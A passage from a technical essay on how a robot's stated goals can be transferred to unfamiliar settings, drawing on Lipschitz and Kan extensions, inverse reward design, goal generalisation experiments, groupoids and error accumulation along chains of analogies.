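Even if the robot doesn't know the drum's value, it may know how quickly values change between similar places. A function V is Lipschitz with constant K if, for all places x and y,

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ K · d(x, y),

where d is the distance between them. Each known place then limits the value of an unknown one. Let K be 0.5.

| Known place | Value | Distance from the drum | Lowest value it allows | Highest value it allows |
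|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste bin | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shelf and cabinet | 0.4 | 2 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Cold store | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The drum's value has to satisfy every row, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. For any unknown place y, the limits are

lowest value = the maximum, over known places x, of V(x) − K · d(x, y),

highest value = the minimum, over known places x, of V(x) + K · d(x, y).

These formulas are the McShane–Whitney extensions of V. Both agree with the known values and are Lipschitz with constant K. Any weighted average of them has the same properties, so every value between the limits is possible. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap between the two extensions to measure how strongly the known points constrain a new one. For the drum, the gap is 1, as wide as the whole range of known values, so the known places constrain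 its value only weakly.

A cautious robot can value each unknown place at its lower limit, which puts the drum at −0.5, worse than the waste bin. It never prefers an unknown place to the best known one, because the lower limit is always some known value minus a penalty for distance. But it can use an unknown place when the best known one is unavailable. If the cold store is full and a new refrigerator is at distance 0.5 from it, the refrigerator's lower limit is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the robot chooses it over the shelf.

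*A Cautious Approach to Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) applies this idea to whole sequences of actions. Its algorithm uses recorded experience and upper bounds on the environment's Lipschitz constants to calculate a lower bound on a sequence's total reward. The sequences it chooses tend to avoid regions where performance is uncertain. The exact worst case is hard to find, as Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues explain in a later paper, so the algorithm uses a simpler bound whose tightness depends on how spread out the recorded samples are.

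An agent can also lose track of the uncertainty by treating a single extension as the true reward. *Dreaming machine learning* (2019) trains an agent for financial markets on half known states and half randomly generated ones, called dreams, whose rewards come from McShane's formula. The agent learns from these extrapolated rewards just as it does from observed ones, however wide the gap between the limits.

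The limits are reliable only if K and d are. The same paper calculates K from the known states, but values may jump elsewhere in ways those states don't show. The laboratory's owner might value used solvent in the drum at 1, because the drum is there to collect it, and a clean mug in the drum at −5. Both values lie outside the calculated limits.

The distances in the table put the drum closest to the waste bin, which a designer might choose if both are open containers for rubbish. A designer who cares more about what a place can safely hold might put the drum at distance 1 from the locked cabinet and 4 from everything else. The range then becomes −0.1 to 0.9. Two places at distance zero must have the same value, so the pullback amounts to setting the distance between each laboratory place and its kitchen partner to zero.

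### What Kan extensions add

The highest and lowest Lipschitz extensions are examples of Kan extensions, the general construction behind the maximum and minimum rules for pushing a goal forward. Lawvere (1973) showed in *Metric Spaces, Generalized Logic, and Closed Categories* that a space with distances is a kind of category, which is a collection of objects with arrows that combine. He noted in a later commentary that McShane's theorem follows from the general theory. Avery (2014) gives the formulas in a post about Lawvere's paper and identifies the highest extension as the left Kan extension and the lowest as the right.

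*Universal Imitation Games* (2024) explains that there is no canonical way to extend a function beyond its data, as ordinary machine learning tries to do. A functor, which is a map that respects the arrows between objects, has just two canonical extensions. Mathematics alone still can't fill in the missing goal, because these extensions depend on the arrows, and in the laboratory the arrows come from the designer's choice of distances.

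The designer can instead use an ordering, which requires less information. If the owner says only that the drum is no worse than the waste bin and no better than the shelf, its value must lie between 0 and 0.4. Shiebler gives an example with yes-or-no labels, where the answer may change from no to yes as a number increases but never back. The known answers are no for 1 and 2, and yes for 3 and 4. One Kan extension switches to yes at 3 and the other just above 2, so they disagree only between 2 and 3. A robot could act where they agree and ask for help where they disagree.

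Without any known answers, one extension is "no" everywhere and the other is "yes" everywhere, so the robot would correctly ask about everything. The extensions can also disagree because the examples contradict the order. If the answers for 5, 6, 7 and 8 are no, yes, no and yes, the extensions disagree from 6 to 7.

Shiebler's shirt classifier learns a transformation of the pictures that minimizes the region of disagreement. This helps a classifier that must always answer, but the same training could remove warnings that a robot needs if it asks when it finds disagreement. This is because both versions of the classifier still made mistakes on new pictures.

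### Describing the situation again

Copycat is a program that works on letter-string puzzles and can revise its description of a problem when it gets stuck. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Almost everyone answers ijl, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter ask the same question about xyz, where this rule fails because z has no successor.

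| Answer | Rule taken from abc → abd |
|---|---|
| xyd | Replace the last letter with d |
| xyz | Replace every c with d |
| xya | Replace the last letter with its successor, and go back to a after z |
| wyz | Replace the first letter with its predecessor |

Many people answer xya. Mitchell and Hofstadter made the alphabet end at z to exclude this answer, so that the solver would have to look at the problem in a new way. They regard wyz as an insightful answer. The string abc is at the start of the alphabet and xyz is at the end, so a can correspond to z, and c to x. The rule then changes in three places, with first becoming last, right becoming left and successor becoming predecessor.

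Hofstadter and Mitchell call such changes slippages in *The Copycat Project*. Copycat stores about 60 concepts in a network, and the closer two concepts are, the more easily one can slip into the other. These distances change as the program works. Many small pieces of code, chosen partly at random, build and break up descriptions of the strings. A number called the temperature measures how disorganised the current description is, and a high temperature makes the program's choices more random. Raising the temperature at a dead end lets the program break up its old description and try another.

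Copycat can give different answers on different runs because of its randomness. The documentation for fargonauts' *Copycat*, a version of the program on GitHub, shows ten runs on the string ppqqrr. Six gave ppqqss, with an average final temperature of 23.4, and four gave ppqqrs, with an average of 37.3. According to the documentation, a more frequent answer is more obvious, and a low final temperature is a sign of elegance. Here the more common answer also had the lower average temperature, but the two measures can disagree.

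The household robot could similarly broaden the kitchen rule "rubbish goes in the bin" to "each kind of waste goes in the container meant for it". The drum would then have a place in the analogy, and the robot would have a goal for the used solvent. Adding the drum to the bin's fibre instead would give the drum the bin's value of 0.

But redescription can also reverse a goal. Applied to ijk, the changes that produce wyz would give hjk, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call downright bizarre because nothing in that problem suggests reading the string backwards. Opposites are close together in Copycat's network, and a laboratory robot that let "cold" slip into "warm" could ruin an enzyme. A low temperature in Copycat means a description is coherent, but like the score in structure mapping, it doesn't measure whether the owner would accept the result.

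The right answer can also depend on facts outside the analogy. If the letters stood for months, going back to the beginning would be correct, because January follows December. Copycat's designers decided in advance whether their alphabet starts again after its last letter, and somebody would have to make the same decision for the drum.

### Treating the gap as uncertainty

A stated goal is evidence about what someone wants in the situations they had in mind when they stated it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turns this idea into a method. In its example, a designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target, but she doesn't think of lava, which the robot then encounters.

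Let w′ be the reward that Alice wrote and w a reward she might really have wanted. The method assumes that

P(w′ given w) is proportional to exp(β · U),

where U is the total reward, as measured by w, that the robot would earn in Alice's training world by following w′. The number β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. The program then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from w′ to the probability of each w. The training world has no lava, so changing the reward for lava changes nothing that the robot does there. Alice's reward therefore gives no evidence about lava, and the robot should remain as uncertain about it as it was at the start. The kitchen has no hazardous-waste drum, so by the same reasoning the kitchen values give no evidence about the drum.

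The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Suppose it considers −1 and 1 equally likely values for the drum. Their average is 0, the same as the waste bin's value, so a robot that plans with the average behaves as if it were certain the drum was worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of possible reward functions and choose the route whose lowest reward across the set is highest, which makes the robot count the drum as −1.

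Worst-case planning requires a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to each other. If the designer sets one action's reward to zero under every sampled w, the robot will choose that action unless another beats it under all of them. Giving the starting state a fixed value builds in a tendency to stay there when the robot is very unsure. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers got the best results using the robot's average experience in the training world as the reference. They think this worked because the test worlds were similar to the training world, apart from the lava.

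The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The inverse method reduced the robot's visits to lava compared with following Alice's reward literally. It still did so when each cell was a list of 50 numbers with no label for lava. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target, much as a coupling has to match the drum with something in the kitchen. The inverse method did worse because sorting the cells transforms their features in a non-linear way, so the program had to find a reward that fitted the robot's behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

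Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The household robot would refuse to put used solvent in the drum, even though it belongs there. They expected that asking the designer further questions would be key. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe, so it can't work well if those features leave out what matters.

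*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same assumption and has the program ask the designer questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines answers about several environments and penalises actions whose reward varies a lot across the sampled possibilities. This penalty can be more cautious than planning for the worst case. Suppose an unfamiliar place is worth either 1 or 3 with equal probability, so its average is 2 and its variance is 1. With a penalty of twice the variance, its score is 0, and the robot prefers a shelf worth 0.4 even though the unfamiliar place is worth at least 1.

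### When the person doesn't know either

Asking works only if somebody has an answer. In a joint post, Stuart Armstrong and Gorman use the term "model splintering" for what happens when concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another, and "value splintering" for cases where this makes a goal invalid. An agent would then need to be able to extend a concept or goal safely from one context to a more general one. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) describe this ability in *Concept Extrapolation* and argue that aligning AI requires it.

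In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong places these problems on a continuum. The question of whether a car painted a new colour is still a car is at one end, and it has a single obvious answer. Changes in the agent's whole account of what exists are at the other end, where it may be very unclear what to do. *Beyond the human training distribution* describes splintering as moving beyond the real and imagined situations about which people have at least vague preferences.

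The drum is probably near the easy end, because anyone who works in the laboratory knows what it is for. But the robot's owner, who supplied the kitchen values, may not know, so the robot has to notice that there is a question and ask the right person. Further along the continuum, a person's answer may be a new decision about what to value. A robot that treats such an answer as a report of an existing preference will be too confident in it.

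### What trained agents do in new situations

A learned policy usually produces an action even in situations its training never covered. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals such policies pursue. They trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents learned a single goal and others learned a second one afterwards, with three million training steps per goal. In some versions, the maze also contained a distractor that gave no reward.

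The researchers then put 298 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each agent reached first, if any. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour and shapes that had never been goals, and ran each pair 100 times. For each of the 108 agents trained without distractors, they fitted one score per object, similar to a chess rating. On pairs left out of the fitting, the scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time, so these agents' choices were mostly consistent even though nothing in their training required it.

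Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The agents still valued features of the first goal after training on the second, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and the new feature less, than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a hidden value and training raises the total value of the goal's features to a fixed target. In a simplified version, every feature starts at 0, all features are equally easy to learn, and the target is 1. Training on a red cross gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. If the next goal is a red ring, its features already total 0.5, so training adds 0.25 to red and 0.25 to ring.

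| Feature | After training on the red cross | After training on the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.25 |

Given a black cross and a black ring, this agent prefers the cross, although its most recent training rewarded only rings. If it had trained only on the red ring, the ring shape would have a value of 0.5. The full model also includes differences in how quickly agents learn each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another. The researchers fitted this model only to agents trained on one goal, but it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two.

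The study covers one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one family of mazes, with one training run for each sequence of goals. Training order did have effects, but a version of the model that ignored order did nearly as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

These results suggest that leaving the drum's value unspecified won't make the household robot neutral about it. A robot trained to put rubbish in a round kitchen bin might value the drum because it is round too, and later training in the laboratory might not remove that preference. In Brown and Young's model, training on one goal raises the value of other objects according to how similar they are to it. The measure of similarity depends on the network, so the trained network will have a distance between the drum and the bin even if the designer doesn't choose one.

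## What do groupoids offer that groups do not?

A groupoid, unlike a group, lets two transformations combine only when one ends where the other begins. It can therefore include both the household robot's map from laboratory to kitchen and its map from garage to shed, even though the two can't be combined. This lets us state exactly which goals a set of maps can transfer, and the robot can check whether a goal qualifies before it leaves the source setting.

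### Rooms and the arrows between them

A groupoid has objects and arrows, and each arrow leads from one object to another or back to the same one. Every object has an arrow that changes nothing, every arrow has an inverse, and an arrow from A to B followed by one from B to C gives an arrow from A to C.

Let the objects be three empty rooms: two squares of the same size, A and B, and an L-shaped room with arms of different lengths. An arrow is a way of laying one room's floor plan exactly over another's or its own, with turns and flips allowed. A square fits over an equal square in eight ways (four rotations, each with or without a flip), so eight arrows lead from A to B, eight lead back, and eight lead from each square room to itself. The L-shaped room fits over itself in only one way and doesn't fit over a square, so its only arrow is the one that leaves it unchanged.

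The arrows from an object back to itself form a group, called its isotropy group. Each square room's isotropy group has eight arrows, and the L-shaped room's has one.

A group could also describe this building, but each of its elements would have to specify what happens in every room at once, such as "turn A by ninety degrees, flip B and leave the L-shaped room alone". The group has 128 elements, while the groupoid has 33 arrows. With ten equal square rooms, the group would have about 3.9 quadrillion elements and the groupoid 800 arrows. Both descriptions put the same conditions on a goal, but the robot needs only one arrow to carry a goal from A to B and can ignore the other rooms.

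### Which goals survive the journey

Let g_A be the goal in room A, and let αg_A be the goal that results from carrying it along an arrow α. For example, "stand on this spot" becomes "stand on the spot that α lays it over". An assignment of goals to rooms is equivariant if, for every arrow α from A to B,

g_B = αg_A.

Suppose the owner gives the robot a goal g in room A only. This goal extends consistently to every room connected to A exactly when hg = g for every arrow h in the isotropy group of A. The extension is then unique.

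The condition is necessary because h leads from A to A, so the equation for α = h becomes g = hg.

To show that the condition is sufficient, we choose any arrow α from A to B and set g_B = αg. This goal does not depend on which arrow we choose. If β is another arrow from A to B, then h = α⁻¹β is an isotropy arrow at A and so fixes g, which gives βg = αhg = αg. If γ is an arrow from B to C, then γα is an arrow from A to C, so g_C = γαg = γg_B, as equivariance requires. Equivariance also requires g_B = αg, so the extension is unique.

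*Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo, 2026) uses the same argument to classify the maps that a network layer can apply at each point. It also requires a layer's bias, the constant the layer adds to its output, to satisfy the equation for g_B.

The condition separates goals in the square room as follows.

| Goal in room A | Isotropy arrows that leave it fixed | Possible goals in room B |
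|---|---|---|
| Stand in the centre | 8 | 1 |
| Stand in the north-east corner | 2 | 4 |
| Walk clockwise round the walls | 4 | 2 |
| Stand in any corner | 8 | 1 |

The goal "stand in the centre" transfers to B, but "stand in the north-east corner" doesn't, because the eight arrows to B send that corner to all four corners, two arrows to each, and the floor plans give no reason to prefer one. Only the identity arrow and the flip across the diagonal through the north-east corner leave the corner goal fixed. In general, the number of possible goals in B is the size of the isotropy group divided by the number of its arrows that leave the original goal fixed.

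The robot can find this out by examining only room A. In the earlier example, a fridge, a worktop and an oven stand in an evenly spaced row. If the robot knows only the distances between them, the row has two isotropy arrows, one of which reverses it. Reversal turns "put the milk in the fridge" into "put the milk in the oven", so the robot can tell that the goal is ambiguous before it has seen the laboratory. The goal of the walker that learned to move backward is ambiguous for the same reason.

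The average position of the four corners is the centre, which is a different goal. "Stand in any corner" transfers, but it is less specific than what the owner asked for. A better solution is to record more about the rooms. If each room has a door in the middle of one wall, and arrows must take doors to doors, only two arrows remain from A to B and the corner has two possible images. If the doors are off-centre in matching places, only one arrow remains and every goal transfers, but a room with its door somewhere else is no longer connected to A.

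The result therefore depends on which arrows the designer allows. The owner may have a good reason for a goal that fails the test, such as wanting the robot in the north-east corner because the light is good there, which no floor plan shows. A goal can also pass the test and still be wrong. If the plan leaves out an open hatch in the middle of a room's floor, "Stand in the centre" will still transfer to that room.

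### Symmetries that cover only part of a setting

In a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, the instruction "shift one cell to the right" works from cells 0 to 3, but a wall blocks it at cell 4. Shifting right and then left returns you to your starting cell from cells 0 to 3 but is undefined at cell 4, so it isn't quite the same as doing nothing.

Mathematicians describe maps like this in several ways. A *partial group action* keeps a group, here the integers under addition, but lets each member act on only part of the set. Wherever two successive steps are both defined, they must agree with the single step that combines them. A *pseudogroup* is a collection of one-to-one maps between regions that includes their inverses and composites, and it doesn't need a group. In an *inverse semigroup*, any two maps can be combined, but the result is defined only where both steps work, which may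 be nowhere. Each map b has a partner b⁻¹ such that doing b, then b⁻¹, then b again is the same as doing b once.

Partial group actions, inverse semigroups and groupoids are closely related. Exel (1995), in *Partial actions of groups and actions of inverse semigroups*, constructed for every group an inverse semigroup whose actions correspond one-to-one to the group's partial actions. *Globalization of Partial Actions of Ordered Groupoids on Rings* (2024) restates a theorem that inverse semigroups are equivalent to groupoids with a suitable ordering of their arrows. Ibort and colleagues choose groupoids to describe partial symmetry because groupoids come with a theory of isotropy and of how arrows act on data. They don't argue that partial symmetry has to be described this way.

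In a groupoid for the corridor, the objects are the cells, and an arrow leads from cell x to cell x + n whenever both exist. Each arrow acts on only one cell. To transfer a route or a table of values, the robot needs a family of arrows that together move a whole region, which Ibort and colleagues call a local bisection. Two designers who start with the same groupoid can get different conditions on a goal because they allow different bisections.

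Partial symmetries can also hold for fewer cells when a calculation has several steps. Ibort and colleagues give an example on the five cells, where each cell holds a number and a step replaces it with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. For cells 0 to 3, stepping once and then shifting right gives the same result as shifting first, as long as we ignore whatever falls outside the region. But if we put a 1 in cell 0 and take two steps, shifting afterwards leaves a 1 in cell 1, while shifting first leaves a 2 there. This is because the shifted number can travel left to cell 0 and back, whereas before the shift there was no cell to its left. For two steps, the symmetry still holds for cells 1 and 2.

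They prove how large this margin has to be. If a network has n linear layers that each reach r cells, the symmetry holds for cells more than r times n/2 (rounded down) from the edge of the region. With nonlinear functions between the layers, the guaranteed margin grows to (n − 1)r. In a trained nonlinear network with n = 4 and r = 2, the symmetry failed at a margin of 4 and held at 6.

An agent that plans by repeated backups has the same difficulty, because each backup brings in information from one step further away. The robot may be able to copy a reward to the whole region where two settings match, but the values it calculates from that reward may differ between the settings near the region's edge.

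### Are groups enough after all?

Kellendonk and Lawson proved in 2004 that every partial group action on a set is the restriction of a full action on a larger set. *Transitive Partial Actions of Groups* starts from this result. For the five-cell corridor, the larger set is an infinite corridor, where every shift is defined at every cell.

Megrelishvili (2000), in *Groupoid Preactions by partial homeomorphisms and homogenizations*, gives a construction that starts from a groupoid of partial maps and doesn't need a group to begin with. It generates a group from the arrows by treating every sequence of arrows as a member, cancelling those that change nothing and merging neighbours that combine. It then takes all pairs (g, x), where g is in the group and x is an original place, and reads each pair as "the place where g takes x". Two pairs count as the same place if the original maps already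 say so:

(g, x) = (gh, y) whenever h takes y to x.

The robot's maps from laboratory to kitchen and from garage to shed can now be composed, but the composite sends the laboratory's cold store to a place outside all four rooms that exists only as a formal pair. Demeneghi and Tasca (2023), in *Globalization of partial inverse semigroupoid actions on sets*, prove one theorem that covers groups, groupoids and inverse semigroups.

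In one sense, then, groups are enough. Suppose a goal is a table of values in which matched places must have equal values. Each new place is the image of an original place x under some g, so it must have the same value as x. If two original places x and y have the same new place as an image, the original maps already match x with y, so their values were already equal. The larger set therefore allows exactly the same goals on the original places and doesn't make an ambiguous goal clearer.

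But the theorem is about sets, and a task also has dynamics. Moving right always works in the infinite corridor, but in the real one a robot that tries to move right from cell 4 stays where it is. A robot that plans with the larger symmetry will therefore try to move through the wall. When a set has additional structure, an extension may not exist. Khrypchenko and Novikov (2016), in *Reflectors and globalizations of partial actions of groups*, study when one exists for sets with algebraic operations, and the 2024 work on rings finds that an extension requires an extra condition.

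The fact that a match extends to a symmetry of a larger space is also very weak evidence that the match is meaningful. *Globalization of confluent partial actions on topological and metric spaces* (2004) shows that every metric space, even one with no symmetry of its own, fits inside an ultrahomogeneous space, where any distance-preserving match between two finite parts extends to a symmetry of the whole.

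### Theorems about networks

De Haan's thesis, *Machine learning with generalised symmetries* (2025), extends equivariant networks from groups to groupoids by using natural transformations. A natural transformation has a separate map Φ_A for each object A, and for every arrow α from A to B it satisfies

Φ_B(αx) = αΦ_A(x).

If Φ turns a demonstration x into a goal and is natural, rearranging the room and the demonstration in the same way changes the inferred goal to match. Its maps for unconnected objects can be completely different. *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the advantage for graphs (networks of points and links). An ordinary equivariant layer applies the same transformation to every graph, whereas a natural one can treat different graphs differently.

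Maruyama (2025), in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, goes further and allows arrows without inverses. The main theorem is that, under some technical conditions, these networks can approximate any continuous equivariant transformation as closely as desired. Astwood (2026), in *Theoretical Aspects of Lie Groupoid and Lie Algebroid Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, works with Lie groupoids, whose objects and arrows form smooth spaces, as when a robot can turn by any angle. Astwood proves that several kinds of layer are equivariant and that they are special cases of Maruyama's. The number of arrows can grow with the square of the number of points, so such networks could require a lot of computation. Both works are theoretical, and Astwood notes that applications of groupoid-equivariant networks have only begun to appear.

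### What the experiments measured

*Natural Graph Networks* (2020), earlier work by de Haan and others, reports competitive results on graph benchmarks. *Disentangling Hyperedges through the Lens of Category Theory* (2025) reports that removing the naturality condition from a network that classifies cancers into subtypes lowered its score for all six cancers, by 1.5 to 5.4 percentage points. For three of them, however, the drop was smaller than the reported spread of the scores.

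Ibort and colleagues tested their theory on a problem like finding the steady temperature across a rectangular plate from the heat sources inside it and the temperatures along its edge. Their arrows must take edges to edges and corners to corners, so a point inside the plate can be turned in any direction, but a point on the edge has only one reflection. Chang and colleagues handle boundaries differently, by starting with a full group and training a gate to switch it off where the symmetry fails.

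The groupoid network's error was about a quarter of that of an ordinary convolutional network with a similar number of parameters. Its assumption of partial symmetries was useful even though it was incorrect. The exact solution doesn't have those symmetries, because the temperature at each point depends on the whole plate. When only the temperatures at the corners mattered, an ordinary network did slightly better, with an error of 0.0016 compared with the groupoid network's 0.0024.

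*Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a test of goals. The agent crosses a gridworld and sees only the 3 × 3 window of cells around it. If the window is a rotated or flipped copy of one it has seen before, the agent reuses the action values it learned there, rotating or flipping the actions to match. Grouping windows this way reduced the 40,000 cells of one 200 × 200 grid to about 1,350 kinds of window. In large grids crowded with obstacles, the agent learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning at first and then overtook it. The paper reports these results as plotted curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

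The isotropy condition helps explain why the agent generalised too much in sparse grids. An empty window has all eight rotations and flips as symmetries, and only the identity leaves every direction fixed. If the agent averages its values over these symmetries, as Opperman and colleagues suggest, the values favour no direction. Even without averaging, the agent uses the same values for an empty window east of the goal as for one west of it, although it should move in opposite directions. Opperman and colleagues require an arrow to preserve rewards and transition probabilities, but two windows can look alike without leading to the same places.

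In this experiment, the goal is always at the centre of the grid and the agent learns from rewards in the grid where it acts, so it doesn't test goal transfer. The other experiments don't involve agents with goals, and nobody seems to have tested goal transfer with a groupoid. Even a simple test would be informative, such as training an agent to stand in the north-east corner of one square room and recording where it goes in another.

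### Arrows without inverses

Every arrow in a groupoid has an inverse, but the map f from laboratory to kitchen has none, because it sends both the open shelf and the locked cabinet to the cupboard. If we make each place an object, with one arrow from the shelf to the cupboard and another from the cabinet to the cupboard, the groupoid must also contain the inverse of the second arrow. Following the first arrow and then that inverse gives an arrow from shelf to cabinet, so merging the two places in the kitchen makes them symmetric in the laboratory. If we leave out either arrow, the place it starts from no longer gets a goal from the cupboard.

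*Categorical Deep Learning* (2024) notes that group-based theories can represent only symmetries, which are invertible, while many operations that a network might need to follow are not. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) likewise finds that symmetry-based representations can describe only worlds whose transformations form groups. It studies other algebras for worlds with features common in simple reinforcement learning tasks.

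A category keeps the objects, the arrows and the rule for combining them, but doesn't require inverses. In Maruyama's version, the bias at the start of an arrow must equal the bias at its end, brought back along the arrow. If we leave out the hazardous-waste drum, take f as the arrow and read the biases as goals, this becomes

laboratory goal = R∘f,

where R is the kitchen goal. This is the pullback, so the natural condition on goals still makes sense without inverses. Maruyama's theorem about networks doesn't cover f as an arrow between whole rooms, though. One of its conditions requires a map back from the kitchen that returns every laboratory place to itself, and no map can do this for both the shelf and the cabinet.

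Making each place an object avoids this problem and also allows arrows that discard information. Suppose the cupboard has two values, 0.4 for storing a mug and 1 for keeping bleach away from a toddler. The arrow from the shelf can bring back only the first value and the arrow from the cabinet only the second, so the two places get different goals. In a groupoid, every arrow must carry the whole goal reversibly.

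Without inverses, however, testing a goal within a single room is no longer enough. Suppose two maps lead from laboratory to kitchen, one sending the cold store to the fridge and the other to the oven, and the kitchen's only arrow to itself is the identity. Every kitchen goal passes the isotropy test, yet one map gives the cold store a value of 1 for milk and the other gives it 0. In a groupoid, going back along one map and out along the other would produce a kitchen symmetry that swaps the fridge and the oven, and the test would reveal the conflict. In a category without inverses, the robot has to compare the goals given by every pair of arrows with the same start and end.

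## What happens to a goal carried through a chain of analogies?

Suppose the household robot moves from the laboratory to a field station, where somebody tells it to tidy up as it did in the laboratory. Besides the map f from laboratory to kitchen, it now has a map g from field station to laboratory. It can give each station place x the value R(f(g(x))), where R is the kitchen goal. Pulling R back in two steps gives the same result as pulling it back once along the combined map, so copying the goal adds no error. The errors come from the maps, and they build up differently for each kind of map.

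### How the maps combine

When partial maps are chained, situations can be lost at each step. A station place gets a kitchen value only if g is defined there and f is defined at the laboratory place it leads to. If the station has a hazardous-waste drum, g can match it with the laboratory's drum, but the station's drum gets no kitchen value because f is undefined at the laboratory's drum. If each of ten steps keeps 90% of the situations and the losses are independent, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% remain. Without independence, the share remaining could be as high as 90%, if every step drops the same tenth, or as low as zero, if every step drops a different tenth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula as a conceptual model of how a user's intentions fade along a chain of AI agents. A loss of 3% per step becomes 14.1% after five steps and 26.3% after ten.

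Each many-to-one map in the chain makes more places share a value. The laboratory's shelf and cabinet already share the cupboard's value. If g sends two station places to each of them, all four station places share that value too. If every step maps two new places to each earlier one, 1,024 places share each value after ten steps. No later step can separate them, because a pullback adds no new values. The kitchen has four values, so the tenth setting has at most four, however many places it contains.

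Soft maps blur. Suppose every setting has one cold place and one warm place, and each step gives a weight of 0.9 to the right match and 0.1 to the wrong one. If the right match has weight p so far, its weight after the next step is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

where 0.1(1 − p) comes from mistakes that cancel earlier mistakes. Starting from p = 1, the weight after n steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.55 after ten. If milk is worth 1 in the cold place and 0 in the warm one, the robot now values them at 0.55 and 0.45. It still ranks them correctly, but a slightly longer walk to the cold place could change its choice.

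Approximate maps add error. Let V₀, V₁ and V₂ be the values the owner really wants in the kitchen, the laboratory and the station. Suppose V₁(y) differs from V₀(f(y)) by at most e₁ for every laboratory place y, and V₂(x) differs from V₁(g(x)) by at most e₂ for every station place x. Then

V₂(x) − V₀(f(g(x))) = [V₂(x) − V₁(g(x))] + [V₁(g(x)) − V₀(f(g(x)))].

The first bracket is at most e₂ in size and the second at most e₁, so the total error is at most e₁ + e₂. Single-step bounds on values, such as those for approximate and soft homomorphisms, add up in the same way. But the bound on the first bracket has to hold at every laboratory place. If it holds only on average, g may send most of the station to the few places where the error is large.

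The total also depends on the direction of the errors. If each of ten steps overvalues a place by 0.05, the final error is 0.5. If each error is instead independent and equally likely to be +0.05 or −0.05, the errors partly cancel and the typical total is 0.05 × √10 ≈ 0.16. Random errors of ±0.1 give a typical total of 0.32, so a consistent bias can do more harm over a long chain than random errors twice its size.

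Under some measures, the error of a chain can exceed the sum of the errors of its steps. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) simplify a model of a room with two air conditioners. Removing the influence of one air conditioner changes the predicted temperatures by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.22, and then removing the other changes them by 0.39, but the divergence between the first model and the last is 1.52. The first model predicts a temperature above the minimum in 39% of cases, and the last in 0.01%. A measure that Rischel and Weichwald designed to be compositional gives 0.2 and 0.22 for the steps and 0.37 overall, which is less than their sum. De Blanc's method for moving a goal into a new model of the world chooses its maps by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a series of good translations could add up to a bad one. *Quantifying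 Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives an example in which a simplified model has no error on either of two consecutive parts but has an error on the whole.

Exact group elements have none of these problems. Ten quarter turns make a half turn, every situation still has exactly one partner, and the robot can undo the whole chain. However, if one of those turns was a mistake, the chain carries the mistake through unchanged.

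### Two routes to the same place

Let A, B and C be square rooms of the same size. The robot's direct map from A to C keeps north pointing north, but its maps from A to B and from B to C together make a quarter turn anticlockwise. The goal "stand in the north-east corner" of A therefore becomes the north-east corner of C under the direct map, but the north-west corner when carried through B.

The robot can measure the discrepancy by carrying the goal out by one route and back by the other. The goal of standing in the centre returns unchanged, while the corner goal returns as a different corner. A goal is independent of the route exactly when every such loop leaves it unchanged, as with the isotropy condition for groupoids.

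A set of maps is *cycle-consistent* if every loop of maps returns each item to where it started. Computer vision researchers use this condition when matching points across many pictures of an object. Some points are hidden in some pictures, so *Synchronisation of Partial Multi-Matchings via Non-negative Factorisations* (2018) requires only that any point that comes back comes back to itself. For three pictures, *Fast, Accurate and Memory-Efficient Partial Permutation Synchronization* (2022) gives an equivalent test, which is that for any three points, one from each picture, if two of the three possible matches hold, the third must hold too. If the maps run in only one direction, the robot can check whether two routes with the same start and end agree, a condition that *Quantum Permutation Synchronization* (2021) calls path invariance.

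*Synchronisation* means adjusting the maps until the loops close. Suppose the turns from A to B, B to C and C back to A should add up to zero but add up to 3 degrees. The least-squares correction subtracts 1 degree from each. This is sensible if all three maps are slightly wrong. If only one map is wrong, by 3 degrees, the correction leaves it wrong by 2 degrees and makes each of the others wrong by 1.

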